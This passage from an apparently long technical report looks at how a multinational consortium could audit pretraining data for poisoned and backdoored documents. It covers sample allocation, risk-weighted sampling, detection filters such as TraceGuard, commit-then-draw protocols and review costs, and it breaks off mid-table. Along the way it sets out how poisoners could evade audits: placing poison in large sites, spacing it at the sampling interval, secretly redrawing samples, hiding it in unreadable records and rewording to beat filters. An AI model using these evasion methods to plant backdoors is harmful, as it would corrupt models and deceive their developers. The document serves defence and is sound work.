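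Concentrating the sample on one contributor can be better when a single poisoned document isn't enough to reveal the attack. In one of the attacks described earlier, each example looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer might need to see at least two. Suppose two are needed, the five contributors are of equal size, and the auditor can afford to review only 1.2 million documents. A sample spread evenly has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of containing two poisoned documents, while a sample from one contributor chosen at random has about a 1 in 500 chance. Both chances are too low to be useful. With 119 million documents, the spread sample is again far better, at 80% against 20% at most, so a consortium with enough money for a serious audit should spread its sample across contributors.

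Announcing the plan does no harm either. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat an inspector who publicly commits to a strategy as the leader in the game. If the plan has no weak spots, an attacker gains nothing from knowing it. The auditor can publish the fraction sampled from each contributor, as long as nobody knows in advance which documents will be drawn.

### Whole files and whole websites

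A corpus can also be divided by file or, for most of its documents, by website. An auditor might prefer to sample some of these groups and read everything in them, which is called cluster sampling. Opening a few files is easier than fetching millions of scattered documents, and the method works well if the bad documents are scattered across the groups.

Suppose the consortium stores its 10 billion documents in 100,000 files of 100,000 documents each, and the auditor reads 1,191 whole files, or 119 million documents. The auditor misses the poison unless one of those files contains some of it, so the number of files that contain poison replaces K.

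| Files containing the 250 poisoned documents | Reading 1,191 whole files | Reading 119 million single documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 95% |
| 50 | 45% | 95% |
| 250 | 95% | 95% |

The right-hand column never changes, because each document has the same chance of selection wherever it is. Drawing files first and then reading only part of each one helps a little, but the chance of detecting poison confined to a single file can't exceed the share of files the auditor opens. A 95% chance would require opening at least 95% of the files.

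Food inspectors have the same trouble with contamination concentrated in one part of a batch. Food Safety Magazine recommends larger samples from many more points, ideally chosen at random. A consortium has an easier remedy, because it can shuffle the documents before writing the files. The 250 poisoned documents would then land in almost 250 different files, and reading whole files would work as well as reading single documents. The consortium must do the shuffling itself rather than leave it to the contributor.

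#### One document from every website

An auditor might instead take one document from every website, so that no site escapes altogether. Suppose the corpus contains 50 million websites with an average of 200 documents each. The auditor then reads 50 million documents, or 0.5% of the corpus. How well this works depends on where the attacker put the poison:

| Where the 250 poisoned documents are | One document from each website | 50 million documents at random |
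|---|---|---|
| One website with 250 documents, all poisoned | 100% | 71% |
| 250 websites with 200 documents each, one poisoned in each | 71% | 71% |
| One website with 10 million documents | 0.0025% | 71% |

Sampling each source separately works very well against someone who sets up a website only to carry poison, but it doesn't help against someone who slips the same 250 documents into a very large site. A contributor who knows the rule will choose the large site. An outsider who posts in comment sections might too, since these are often on large websites.

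Taking one document from each website therefore makes sense only in addition to the full random sample. If the auditor used 50 million of the 119 million documents for it and drew the rest at random, the chance of finding poison in the very large website would fall from 95% to about 82%. Keeping that chance at 95% would mean reading the 50 million as extra documents, for a total of 169 million. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much the members fear purpose-built websites, and an automatic check for new or obscure sites might catch them with less work.

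Clustering does help once the auditor has found one poisoned document. If an attacker put all 250 on one purpose-built website, one person could read the other 249 in about 12 hours.

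## What does weighting the sample by risk gain, and when does it fail?

An auditor who knows roughly where the poison is can read far fewer documents. If a group of documents makes up 1% of the corpus in the running example and holds half of the poison, reading about 2.4 million documents from that group gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. A uniform sample of the whole corpus needs 119 million documents for the same chance. But a poisoner who knows which documents look suspicious will avoid that group, and an audit confined to it will then find nothing. The sensible compromise is to keep most of the budget for a uniform sample and spend a few per cent on the suspicious documents.

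Reading the same fraction of every part of the training data is the safest plan against an attacker who could have put the poison anywhere. Risk-weighted sampling instead gives documents judged more suspicious a higher chance of being drawn. The figures below assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document they read.

### When documents have different chances

Let pᵢ be the chance that the auditor draws document i, and suppose the auditor decides on each document independently. A poisoned document escapes with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the detection probability is

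P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all K poisoned documents together. If three poisoned documents have chances of 50%, 10% and 1%, all three escape with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 45%, and the audit succeeds 55% of the time. Nearly all of that comes from the first document. If every document has the same chance f, the formula becomes the power formula again.

The expected number of documents read is the sum of pᵢ over the whole corpus, including the clean documents that do not appear in the formula. Raising pᵢ for some documents therefore means lowering it for others or reading more documents overall.

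The value of suspecting a group of documents depends on the group's lift, which is its share of the poisoned documents divided by its share of all documents. A group with 1% of the documents and 50% of the poisoned ones has a lift of 50, meaning poisoned documents are 50 times as common there as in the whole corpus. A group that size can have a lift of at most 100, which it reaches if it holds all the poisoned documents.

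### Reading the densest group first

If the auditor knows how dense the poison is in each group, the best plan is to read the densest group in full before moving on to the next. Each document from a group in which a fraction d is poisoned leaves a chance of 1 − d that the auditor has still found nothing. A document from a denser group therefore always reduces the chance of a miss by more. The argument gets stronger as the reading goes on, because the same poisoned documents are now hidden among fewer unread ones. (A tiny group that certainly holds poison can be an exception, since the auditor can finish it and be sure of a find.)

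An auditor who thinks half of the poison is in one group, and who can read 2.4 million documents, has a 95% chance of success by reading only from that group. The auditor might instinctively take only half of the documents from there, which lowers the chance to 78%.

The group in the example has 100 million documents, of which 125 are poisoned. The formula for the sampling fraction gives 1 − 0.05^(1/125), or 2.37% of the group. One person would need about 60 working years to read that many documents, compared with 3,000 for the uniform sample. The saving shrinks quickly if the group holds less of the poison:

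| Poisoned documents in the 1% group | Lift | Documents to read in the group for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (2% of the poison) | 2 | 45 million |
| 25 (10%) | 10 | 11.3 million |
| 125 (50%) | 50 | 2.4 million |
| 250 (100%) | 100 | 1.2 million |

When the lift is large, the sample is close to 119 million divided by the lift.

#### Half of the poison, or half a chance of all of it

In the example, the lift is 50 and half of the poisoned documents are certain to be in the group. The lift would also be 50 if the auditor believed the group was equally likely to hold all of the poison or none of it, because the expected share is still half. An audit confined to the group could then succeed at most 50% of the time.

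Suspicion of a particular contributor is usually of this second sort. Contributor E supplies 2% of the corpus, so if E planted all the poison, E's documents have a lift of 50, and reading 2.4 million of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. A member that is 60% sure E is the culprit and reads only E's documents has a 57% chance of finding the poison, and no chance of finding anything the other three planted.

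### The poisoner who knows the scoring

An attacker who knows how the auditor scores documents can keep poisoned documents out of the suspicious group. If all 250 poisoned documents are outside that group, the auditor can read all 100 million documents in it without finding any of them.

An attacker may have little trouble learning how documents are scored. Graf and colleagues assume that even an outsider with no access to a developer's data can run publicly released filters on drafts before posting them. A member of the consortium will normally know the filters already.

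Against an attacker who knows every pᵢ, the detection probability depends only on the lowest one, p_min:

P = 1 − (1 − p_min)^K

As with the contributors' fractions, the lowest value is greatest when all the values are equal. Any weighting therefore lowers the worst case, and the auditor has to decide how large a reduction to accept.

Plant-health inspectors can weight by risk more freely than auditors of training data. Some of the risk-based sampling plans that NAPPO describes inspect certain consignments less intensively, and others skip some consignments altogether, with lighter inspection as an incentive for importers. NAPPO also values inspection as a source of data on where the risk lies, which inspectors can use to adjust the plan. Insects can't exploit such a plan, but a contributor of training data who knows it might deliver clean text until the auditor inspects less, and then add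 the poison.

An auditor of training data cannot learn from results in the same way either. A sample of 119 million documents would contain about three poisoned ones on average, and the audit would stop at the first one found. The auditor will never find enough to show which kinds of document are riskier, so any lift has to come from another source of evidence, such as documents the auditor has planted as a test.

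### Keeping a guaranteed minimum

The auditor can split the budget of 119 million documents evenly between a uniform sample of the whole corpus and a sample of the suspicious group. If none of the poisoned documents are in the group, the uniform sample still has a 77.5% chance of finding at least one. If the group holds 125 poisoned documents, the audit will almost certainly find one, because the second sample covers 60% of the group.

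In general, if the auditor keeps a share u of the budget uniform, the guaranteed minimum is

1 − (1 − uf)^K

Spending a share u of the budget uniformly gives a detection probability of roughly 1 − (1 − P)^u, where P is the detection probability with the whole budget spent uniformly. For P = 95%, it is 1 − 0.05^u. If the rest of the budget covers a fraction f′ of the suspicious group, and the group holds K′ of the K poisoned documents, the chance of a miss falls to (1 − uf)^K × (1 − f′)^K′, where f is the fraction of all documents the whole budget would cover. The table gives results for 119 million documents.

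| Share kept uniform | Documents left for the group | Chance if the poison avoids the group | Chance if 5 of the 250 are in the group | Chance if 125 are in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 2.4 million | 94.7% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 11.9 million | 93.2% | 96.4% | almost 100% |
| 75% | 29.8 million | 89.4% | 98.2% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 59.6 million | 77.5% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
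| 0% | the whole group | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An even split is a poor choice here. Moving the first 2% of the budget to the group loses 0.3 percentage points in the worst case and gains almost five if the suspicion is right. Moving more than 10% makes the worst case noticeably worse and gains little more unless the group holds only a few poisoned documents.

A small share is also right for an auditor who thinks there is an even chance that the group holds all the poisoned documents. With 2% of the budget on the group, the auditor has about a 97% overall chance of finding a poisoned document, compared with 95% for the uniform sample and 50% for reading only the group.

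The auditor can also set the minimum chance of detection first. If the members want at least a 90% chance of finding the poison wherever it is, the uniform sample has to be 91.7 million documents, and the other 27 million can be drawn from the documents they suspect most. Or they can keep the full uniform sample of 119 million and read the 2.4 million as well, which adds 2% to the reading.

A score can save time even if the auditor uses it only to decide which documents to read first. An auditor who starts with the suspicious group will find the first of its 125 poisoned documents after reading about 800,000 documents on average, compared with about 40 million to find the first of all 250 in a uniform sample. If the score is worthless, the auditor will read no more documents on average than in a random order.

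### Sampling by length

Accountants have long used a form of weighted sampling that doesn't require them to suspect any account. In monetary-unit sampling, also called dollar-unit sampling, the auditor treats every dollar in a ledger as an item, draws dollars at random and examines the account that contains each one. An account of $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn as one of $1,000. The National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists a 1973 introduction to the method for practitioners, and describes drawing dollars as essentially equivalent to choosing accounts with probability proportional to their recorded amounts.

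The method suits accountants because an account with a large overstatement has a large recorded balance, so the accounts with the worst errors are the most likely to be drawn. The bibliography also summarises a 1981 study of 81 audits that found some evidence of higher error rates in larger accounts.

The equivalent for a corpus is to draw tokens at random and read the document around each one. A document's chance of selection is then proportional to its length. Whether this helps depends on how long the poisoned documents are compared with the average of 1,000 tokens:

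| Poisoned documents | 119 million drawn uniformly | 119 million drawn by length |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of 200 tokens each | 95% | 45% |
| 250 of 1,680 tokens each | 95% | 99.4% |
| 25 of 16,800 tokens each | 26% | 99.6% |

The middle row has documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and the top row has the short software notes of Hu and colleagues. Sampling by length helps catch an attacker who packs the poison into a few long documents, but it makes one who keeps them short harder to catch. The accountants' version has a similar problem, because an account recorded at far less than its true value has little chance of being drawn. A 1974 article in the same bibliography, on a family of plans that select this way, lists their unbalanced treatment of overstatements and understatements as a weakness.

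The table also overstates the benefit of sampling by length, because this method draws longer documents, which take more time to read. Suppose nine documents in ten have 500 tokens and the tenth has 5,500, for an average of 1,000. Sampling by length would then draw documents averaging 3,250 tokens. An auditor looking for 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens would need only 71 million draws for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, but would read about 230 billion tokens, compared with 119 billion for a uniform sample. Sampling by length reduces the reading only if the poisoned documents are longer than the average document it draws, here 3,250 tokens.

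Cutting long documents into passages is better than either. A uniform 1.19% sample of the passages contains about 119 billion tokens. If no passage is longer than 1,000 tokens and any passage of a poisoned document is enough to identify it, the chance of finding one is about 95% for the 200-token documents and above 99% for the longer ones, which are each cut into several passages.

### What real scores achieve

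Suppose a score flags a share r of the poisoned documents and a share c of the clean ones. When poison is rare, almost all the flagged documents are clean, so the lift of the flagged group is close to r/c. We can use this ratio to compare published filters, though nobody designed them for this purpose.

#### Quality filters

Any consortium would run ordinary quality filters on its text, so it could easily weight its sample toward documents near the filters' thresholds if those were more likely to be poisoned. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested whether they are, using text from tools built to spoil the data that AI companies collect. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, answers web crawlers with freshly generated code and prose that looks normal but contains mistakes. Three annotators checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code documents.

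Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran about 1,000 of the tool's poisoned code documents through the filters developed for the open code-writing model StarCoder2. The filters rejected 6.4% of these documents and 5.0% of raw source files from GitHub, a lift of 1.3 for the rejected group.

Even that small lift does not help the auditor, because the consortium does not train on rejected files. If 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion went through filters with these rates, 234 would remain among 9.5 billion. An auditor would have to read about 121 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding one, slightly more than before filtering.

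The poisoned text did worse under some filters, but for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A learned quality classifier used for the DCLM corpus rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. An auditor who treated low quality as suspicious would therefore be sampling from a group with a lift of 0.65, which is worse than random sampling.

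These documents contain errors, not backdoors, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three attacks that had worked in earlier research, on movie reviews, code completion and a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. For each attack, they compared the poisoned documents with clean versions of them. Under every filter, the two versions' survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The poisoned version sometimes survived more often, for instance because it replaced a curt refusal with a fluent answer.

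Converting a difference in survival to a lift requires knowing the survival rate. If a filter rejected 10% of clean documents, the largest gap in which poisoned documents survived less often than clean ones, 5.9 points, would mean a lift of 1.6 for the rejected group. The largest gap in the other direction would mean a lift of 0.36. Neither would change the auditor's plans much. In the comment-section experiment by Graf and colleagues, the filters similarly rejected poisoned and natural comment pages at almost the same rate, for a lift of 1.02.

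#### Filters built to catch poison

Filters designed to find poison do better on average, but not reliably. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for collections of images paired with text. The filter looks for signs that many examples teach the same false association. It measures, for example, whether similar pictures have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar pictures. It ranks the whole collection on each measure, picks out examples that rank near the top on several, and uses the data to decide how many to remove.

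Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, a lift of about 18. If those rates held for the running example, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document after reading about 6.5 million flagged documents. The table compares these averages with other filters in the same tests and with a few individual results.

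| Score | Poison flagged | Clean data flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | 98.4% | 5.4% | 18 |
| Match between picture and caption, average | 36.5% | 4.6% | 8 |
| Match between picture and caption, best attack | 100% | 4.8% | 21 |
| Match between picture and caption, two of the attacks | 0% | 5.1% to 5.2% | 0 |
| TraceGuard on one attack (BadCLIP++), usual image model | 100% | 4.7% | 21 |
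| TraceGuard on the same attack, another image model | 1% | 5.0% | 0.2 |

Average lift is a poor guide when the attacker chooses the attack. Simply checking whether a picture matches its caption has an average lift of 8, but it flagged none of the poison in two attacks whose captions looked plausible. TraceGuard went from excellent to useless on one attack when Li and colleagues replaced the image model it uses to judge similarity.

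How rare the poison is may matter too. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison from BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed a tenth of the data at each of four poisoning rates below 5% and missed every poisoned example. Rarity alone can't explain this, because TraceGuard caught the same attack in the main test, where the figures imply that only about 0.3% of the examples were poisoned. But the result is not reassuring for a corpus in which one document in 40 million is poisoned, because traces left by many examples acting together should be much fainter there.

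Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. By changing both the images and the wording, an attacker could cut its detection of BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%, but the attack's own success rate fell from 87% to 8%. That would be a good outcome for a consortium, because an attacker who avoided the suspicious group would lose most of the backdoor. With another attack, using two wordings for the target phrase cut detection from 100% to 13% and the lift from 19 to 1.3 without weakening the attack, though results varied a lot between training runs.

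When there was no poison, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of the data from a single source and 20% of a mixture of four sources. A group that makes up 20% of the corpus can have a lift of at most 5, however well the filter catches poison. The errors were also uneven. In the mixture, the filter removed 5.7% of the examples from one source and 41.4% of those from another. An auditor who weighted the sample by a score like that would read some contributors' documents at about seven times the rate of others' for no good reason, and would have trouble explaining the difference to them.

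On one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the remaining 9% were enough for the backdoor to work as well as before. Missing some poisoned examples matters less to an auditor, who needs to find only one, than to someone cleaning the data.

There is less evidence for text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on 100 poisoned maths examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Each method flagged 2% of the set. Most configurations flagged no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which means it caught about 38 of the 100, a lift of roughly 19. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters run by a defender who knew the attack's exact mechanism and target, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences.

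According to Han and colleagues, the 2022 image study with 48 experts also tested five automatic criteria for picking out clean data, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

### Who supplied the document, and who says so

A document's content is a weak guide to whether it is poisoned, so the auditor might do better with its provenance, meaning who supplied it, when, and through whom. This works well against some outsiders. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. If all the poison had come through comments, and such pages made up the same share of the finished corpus, they would have a lift of 29, and a sample of 4 million of them would give a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. If an outsider had put all 250 poisoned documents in Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in one large corpus, the lift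 would be about 1,500, and the auditor would need to sample only 80,000 Wikipedia documents for the same chance.

An auditor could also give extra weight to pages from domains that changed hands shortly before the crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60 by buying expired domains that the collections still linked to.

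The same study traced poisoned documents by their provenance after a search by content failed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues first tried to trace Poison Fountain's output by searching for distinctive strings. This failed because the tool writes new text for every request, and each defect they had confirmed occurred only once in 2,000 documents. They then looked up the web addresses that served the output from three such tools in the records of the Common Crawl archive and found 564 different documents stored in the first half of 2026. They also found one page from a related tool in FineWeb, among the 443 million documents they searched. Its timestamp matched the archive's record to the second.

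That method depends on a record that the suspect does not control. For pages in a public archive, the auditor can look up the address and date independently and check that the text matches the stored copy. For a contributor's digitised archives or government records, the contributor's word may be the only evidence of origin. A dishonest contributor could label its poisoned documents as scans of an old gazette. If the auditor read such archives at a tenth of the usual rate, the chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents hidden there would fall from 95% to 26%.

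Reference data has the same problem. Some filters judge documents by comparing them with a set certified as clean, and a contributor could offer to supply that set. The 2022 study found that five such filters stopped working properly when less than 1% of their clean set was poisoned. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than random.

A contributor's own account of its documents should be able to raise their chance of selection but never lower it below the uniform rate. The auditor can safely give more weight to records it keeps itself or can check with a third party when deciding where to do the extra reading. Text that a member supplies directly worries the other members most, but it may come with few such records beyond the member's name and the delivery date.

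## How must the sample be drawn so that the figures hold?

In the running example, a sample of 119 million documents has a 95% chance of catching the poisoner only if the poisoner cannot foresee or repeat the draw, the consortium trains on exactly the text the auditor sampled from, and the auditor gets to read every document drawn. A contributor that gets around any of these conditions can push that chance close to zero without making the audit report look any different.

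Most of the protection comes from having each contributor fix its list of documents before a public random number determines the sample. If a contributor cannot produce a sampled document, the auditor counts that document as a failure.

### Draws that a contributor can foresee

The auditor's software may pick documents using a starting number, or seed. A contributor who learns the seed can run the same software, see which documents it will pick and put the poison in others, which reduces the chance of detection to zero.

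A contributor who knows only the sampling interval can evade an audit almost as well as one who knows the whole sample. The PCAOB accepts systematic sampling, such as taking every hundredth item from a random starting point, as a form of random selection. An auditor who read every 84th document this way would give each document the same 1.19% chance of selection as a simple random sample of that size. But a contributor who knew the interval could place 250 poisoned documents 84 places apart. The sample would then contain all of them or none, and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 1 in 84, or 1.2%.

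An auditor could draw the documents independently and keep the seed secret, but then every member would have to trust the auditor. Letting each contributor draw its own sample is worse, because contributors have a strong incentive to pick documents that look good.

### Fixing the list before the draw

Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol, NoCherry, that doesn't require the members to trust any one party with the draw. It uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing a single character changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same code. For a contributor to the corpus, the protocol would work like this:

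1. The contributor computes a fingerprint of every document. It mixes in a secret random string each time, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about what the list contains.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints, which also states the sampling rate and which future random number will pick the sample. It sends the list to several independent servers, and each one records the arrival time and returns a signed receipt. A server rejects any list that arrives too late, when the random number is already out or about to appear.
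3. A public service publishes the random number a few seconds later.
4. A fixed formula turns the random number and the list into a sample. Anyone who has both can run the formula and will get the same documents.
5. The contributor hands over those documents, and anyone can check their fingerprints against the list.

The contributor cannot arrange its documents to suit the draw, because nobody knows the random number when the contributor signs the list. It also cannot replace a poisoned document with a clean one afterwards, because the fingerprint would no longer match. This holds as long as at least one of the servers the members rely on reports arrival times honestly, and too few of the random-number service's operators collude to be able to predict its output.

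Karamuk and colleagues use a service called drand, which publishes a random number every three seconds. According to League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, more than twenty independent organisations run it. NIST has specified a similar service that signs and time-stamps its numbers and keeps all past ones public. Under NIST's draft format, each release also commits the service to its next number, so that users can safely combine numbers from several services. Members that distrust one another's agencies could combine a number from each agency's service, so that no member could steer the draw without the others' help.

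The tests so far have used much less data than a training corpus contains. With 100,000 items, a laptop produced the fingerprint list in a fifth of a second, and the list took up about 67 bytes per item. At that rate, the list for 10 billion documents would take up 670 gigabytes, compared with roughly 40 terabytes for the text itself. One such laptop could fingerprint all the text in a little over a day. Karamuk and colleagues see the size of the list as the main obstacle to scaling and suggest a more compact version as future work.

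The list has to name its random number in advance, and they also tested what happens when it does not. In 420 trials, each of three servers used the next number published after the list reached it. The servers disagreed about which number to use in 211 trials, and in 208 of those the samples differed, so a contributor could have shown whichever sample it preferred. When the list named the number, the servers agreed on all 807 submissions they accepted. All three servers ran on a local testbed, so the experiment did not measure delays between countries. A consortium can allow for those delays by using a number from the following day.

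### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A contributor that can secretly redraw the sample does not need to predict it. The contributor can keep drawing until one sample contains none of its poisoned documents, then show the other parties only that sample. If a single draw catches the contributor with probability P, then g independent draws all catch it with probability P^g.

| Secret draws | One draw catches 50% | One draw catches 95% | One draw catches 99% |
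|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% |

A contributor can redraw the sample with very little effort. It knows where its poison is, so a program can check each draw without anyone reading a document. To get a fresh draw, it only has to reorder the list, change the secret strings or add a dummy document. If the audit has a 95% chance of catching the poison, the contributor would need 20 draws on average to get a sample with no poisoned documents.

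A larger sample can offset extra draws, and it needs to grow less than one might expect. Reading 236 million documents would keep the chance of detection at 95% against a contributor with 20 draws, and reading 649 million would do so against a contributor with a million. But the auditor doesn't know how many draws there have been, and preventing extra draws takes much less work than reading another 100 million documents.

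The protocol gives each audit a name agreed in advance so that a contributor can't repeat an audit under the same name. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, and the members require receipts for the same list from every server they chose. One honest server is enough to stop a contributor from completing two audits under one name, even if all the other servers help the contributor cheat.

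A contributor who sees a bad draw could blame a broken server and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, members should ask the servers which list they hold. If a server holds a signed list under the agreed name, that list counts as the audit, and the contributor fails unless it completes that audit. The drawback is that an honest contributor also fails if a server really does break down. A consortium should apply the same rule to a contributor that withdraws its text "for revision" after the draw, and should still read the documents already drawn.

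The figures hold only if each contributor is limited to one identity, because each extra identity brings another draw. Anyone can create a new signing key for free, so Karamuk and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the audit to enforce this limit. Five states can do so fairly easily by agreeing on one key each when they set up the consortium.

### Documents that the contributor cannot produce

A contributor with poison in the sample can also try to avoid detection by claiming that a few files are corrupt, lost or legally protected. If A planted all 250 poisoned documents, the 59.6 million documents drawn from its text would contain three of them on average, so it would not need many excuses. A rule that excused ten missing documents would cut the chance of detection from 95% to about 1 in 4,000. Even excusing one document in a million would let A withhold 59.

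Removing the missing documents from the corpus does not solve the problem, because about 247 poisoned documents would remain, and an attacker who expected the removal would plant a few extra.

Under PCAOB auditing standards, an auditor testing a company's controls should ordinarily count an item that cannot be examined as a failure, and consider why it is missing. When testing account balances, the auditor may leave an item unexamined if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. In a search for poison, a single bad document changes the conclusion, so the auditor has to resolve every unexamined item.

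Election auditors have a proof that this approach is sound. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check random paper ballots, and if the announced winner really lost, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Sometimes auditors can't find a ballot they have drawn. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) prove that the guarantee still holds if auditors treat each such ballot as if it showed whatever would hurt the announced result most. Auditors don't have to assume the worst about missing ballots they didn't draw. *MERGE* (2024) applies the rule to ballots that go missing in the post.

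If a contributor can't produce a sampled document, auditors can treat that as a reason to investigate that contributor's text. This is harsh on an honest contributor whose disk has failed, but such cases would be rare if each contributor deposited an encrypted copy of its text with a neutral party when it signed the list. For a web page, a copy from a public archive would also work if its fingerprint matches.

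### Text that is not on the list

A random sample can only find poisoned documents that are on the list it is drawn from. If only 50 of an attacker's 250 poisoned documents are on the list, the chance of detection is 45%, and if none are, it is zero. The auditor therefore has to sample from a source that would include documents missing from the list, as when looking for debts left out of a company's books. The PCAOB gives the example of using shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

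The list can differ from the training text if it contains web addresses instead of text. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person who checks a page and the person who later downloads it may see different things. An attacker can do this by buying expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten collections they studied. They recommend publishing a fingerprint of every item, and six of the ten collections have adopted this. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also change the fingerprint.

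Deleting documents after the audit does little harm, because every remaining document had a chance of being drawn. Adding documents means the figures no longer hold for the whole dataset, because the new documents had no chance of being drawn. Editing can be just as bad, because a cleaning program that cuts or joins passages may create text that was not in the audited files. The consortium should therefore finish filtering and shuffling before the audit and make the sampling list from the files the training computers will read.

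Whoever runs those computers could still slip in extra text. Counting the documents as the model trains on them would expose additions but not substitutions. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a method in which the trainer hands over its data, code and saved copies of the model. A verifier then re-runs parts of the training and looks for signs that the model had just seen the declared text. These checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original computation, but the researchers concede that any method that needs little computation will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few items.

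*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produced them. The system detected undeclared additions almost every time at the levels that poisoning attacks need, and it slowed training by at most 19% in the main test. If 250 hidden documents each went into a different update, the power formula gives a 92% chance that the replays would catch at least one.

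Liu and Sharma spread the hidden data evenly through the run, but an attacker could concentrate it in a few batches. About four batches of pure poison were enough to teach a model to switch to German in an experiment by Souly and colleagues. Replaying a random 1% of updates would catch at least one of four bad ones only 4% of the time. Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than would suit a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

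Testing the finished model for traces of unlisted documents is a weaker check. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that pretraining documents leave fainter traces than documents used in later training. An auditor would also need to have the suspect document already.

### Text that a member may not read

Privacy and copyright law will stop some members from showing their documents to others. Suppose a tenth of D's 800 million documents are health records that no foreigner may read. If D spread its 250 poisoned documents evenly across the corpus, reading the usual 1.19% of the rest would still give a 93% chance of detection. But D could put all 250 among the health records, and then the chance would be zero even if the auditor read everything else.

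Without reading the text, any member can still confirm for itself when D registered its list, re-run the draw and check that no drawn document is missing. It can then read whatever the law allows and rely on others for the rest, perhaps reviewers in D's country whom both sides accept. If a confidence figure depends on those reviewers, the member can trust it only as far as it trusts them.

Cryptography may eventually help. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, work on proofs that a model was trained on a fixed dataset, without revealing the data. Such a proof would show whether the list was used, but not whether the documents are clean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a scheme that also lets an auditor request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. The auditor could have a filter run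 on D's health records this way and learn only how many it flagged. But if the filter wrongly flagged one clean record in a thousand, a 1.19% sample of the records would produce about 950 false alarms that nobody outside D could investigate. These proofs are also slow. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters.

If some text must stay unread, the auditor could follow PCAOB's advice for partly sampled accounts and set a stricter limit for the sampled part, to leave room for errors in the unread part. If other evidence convinced the auditor that the unread part held at most 150 poisoned documents, the sample would have to be large enough to detect poisoning by as few as 100 documents in the sampled part. That takes about 295 million documents instead of 119 million. Without such evidence about the unread part, no sample is large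 enough.

The simplest solution is to leave unreadable text out of the shared model. In this example that would exclude 80 million documents, or 0.8% of the corpus, but D could still train its own copy of the model on them at home.

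## What confidence can a member buy, and what does a clean sample prove?

A consortium member can buy a 95% chance of catching 250 recognisable poisoned documents for about $50,000 if a cheap language model reads the sample, or about $180 million if people do. At the lower price, the reviewer's ability to recognise the poison matters more than money. The value of a clean sample, in which the auditor found no poisoned document, also depends on that ability. If the reviewer can recognise the poison in only 30% of its possible disguises, a clean 95% audit lowers a 10% suspicion of poisoning to about 7%.

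### What it costs to read a document

At three minutes a document, one person would need about 3,000 working years to read the sample of 119 million documents. Skimming at one minute each would take about 1,000 years. At $30 an hour, a low rate for someone who can tell a hostile command from an ordinary one, careful reading would cost $1.50 a document, or $179 million for the sample, and skimming would cost about $60 million.

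AI companies charge by the token, and the text a model writes (output) costs more than the text it reads (input). Anthropic's *Pricing* for December 2026 lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume jobs such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Customers who can wait pay half as much. OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 has the same discount for batch work and a similar gap between cheap and strong models.

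The table uses the discounted prices and assumes that the model reads 1,000 tokens per document and writes 100, enough for a verdict and a few sentences of explanation.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 119 million documents | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.025 / $0.20 | $5,400 | $450,000 |
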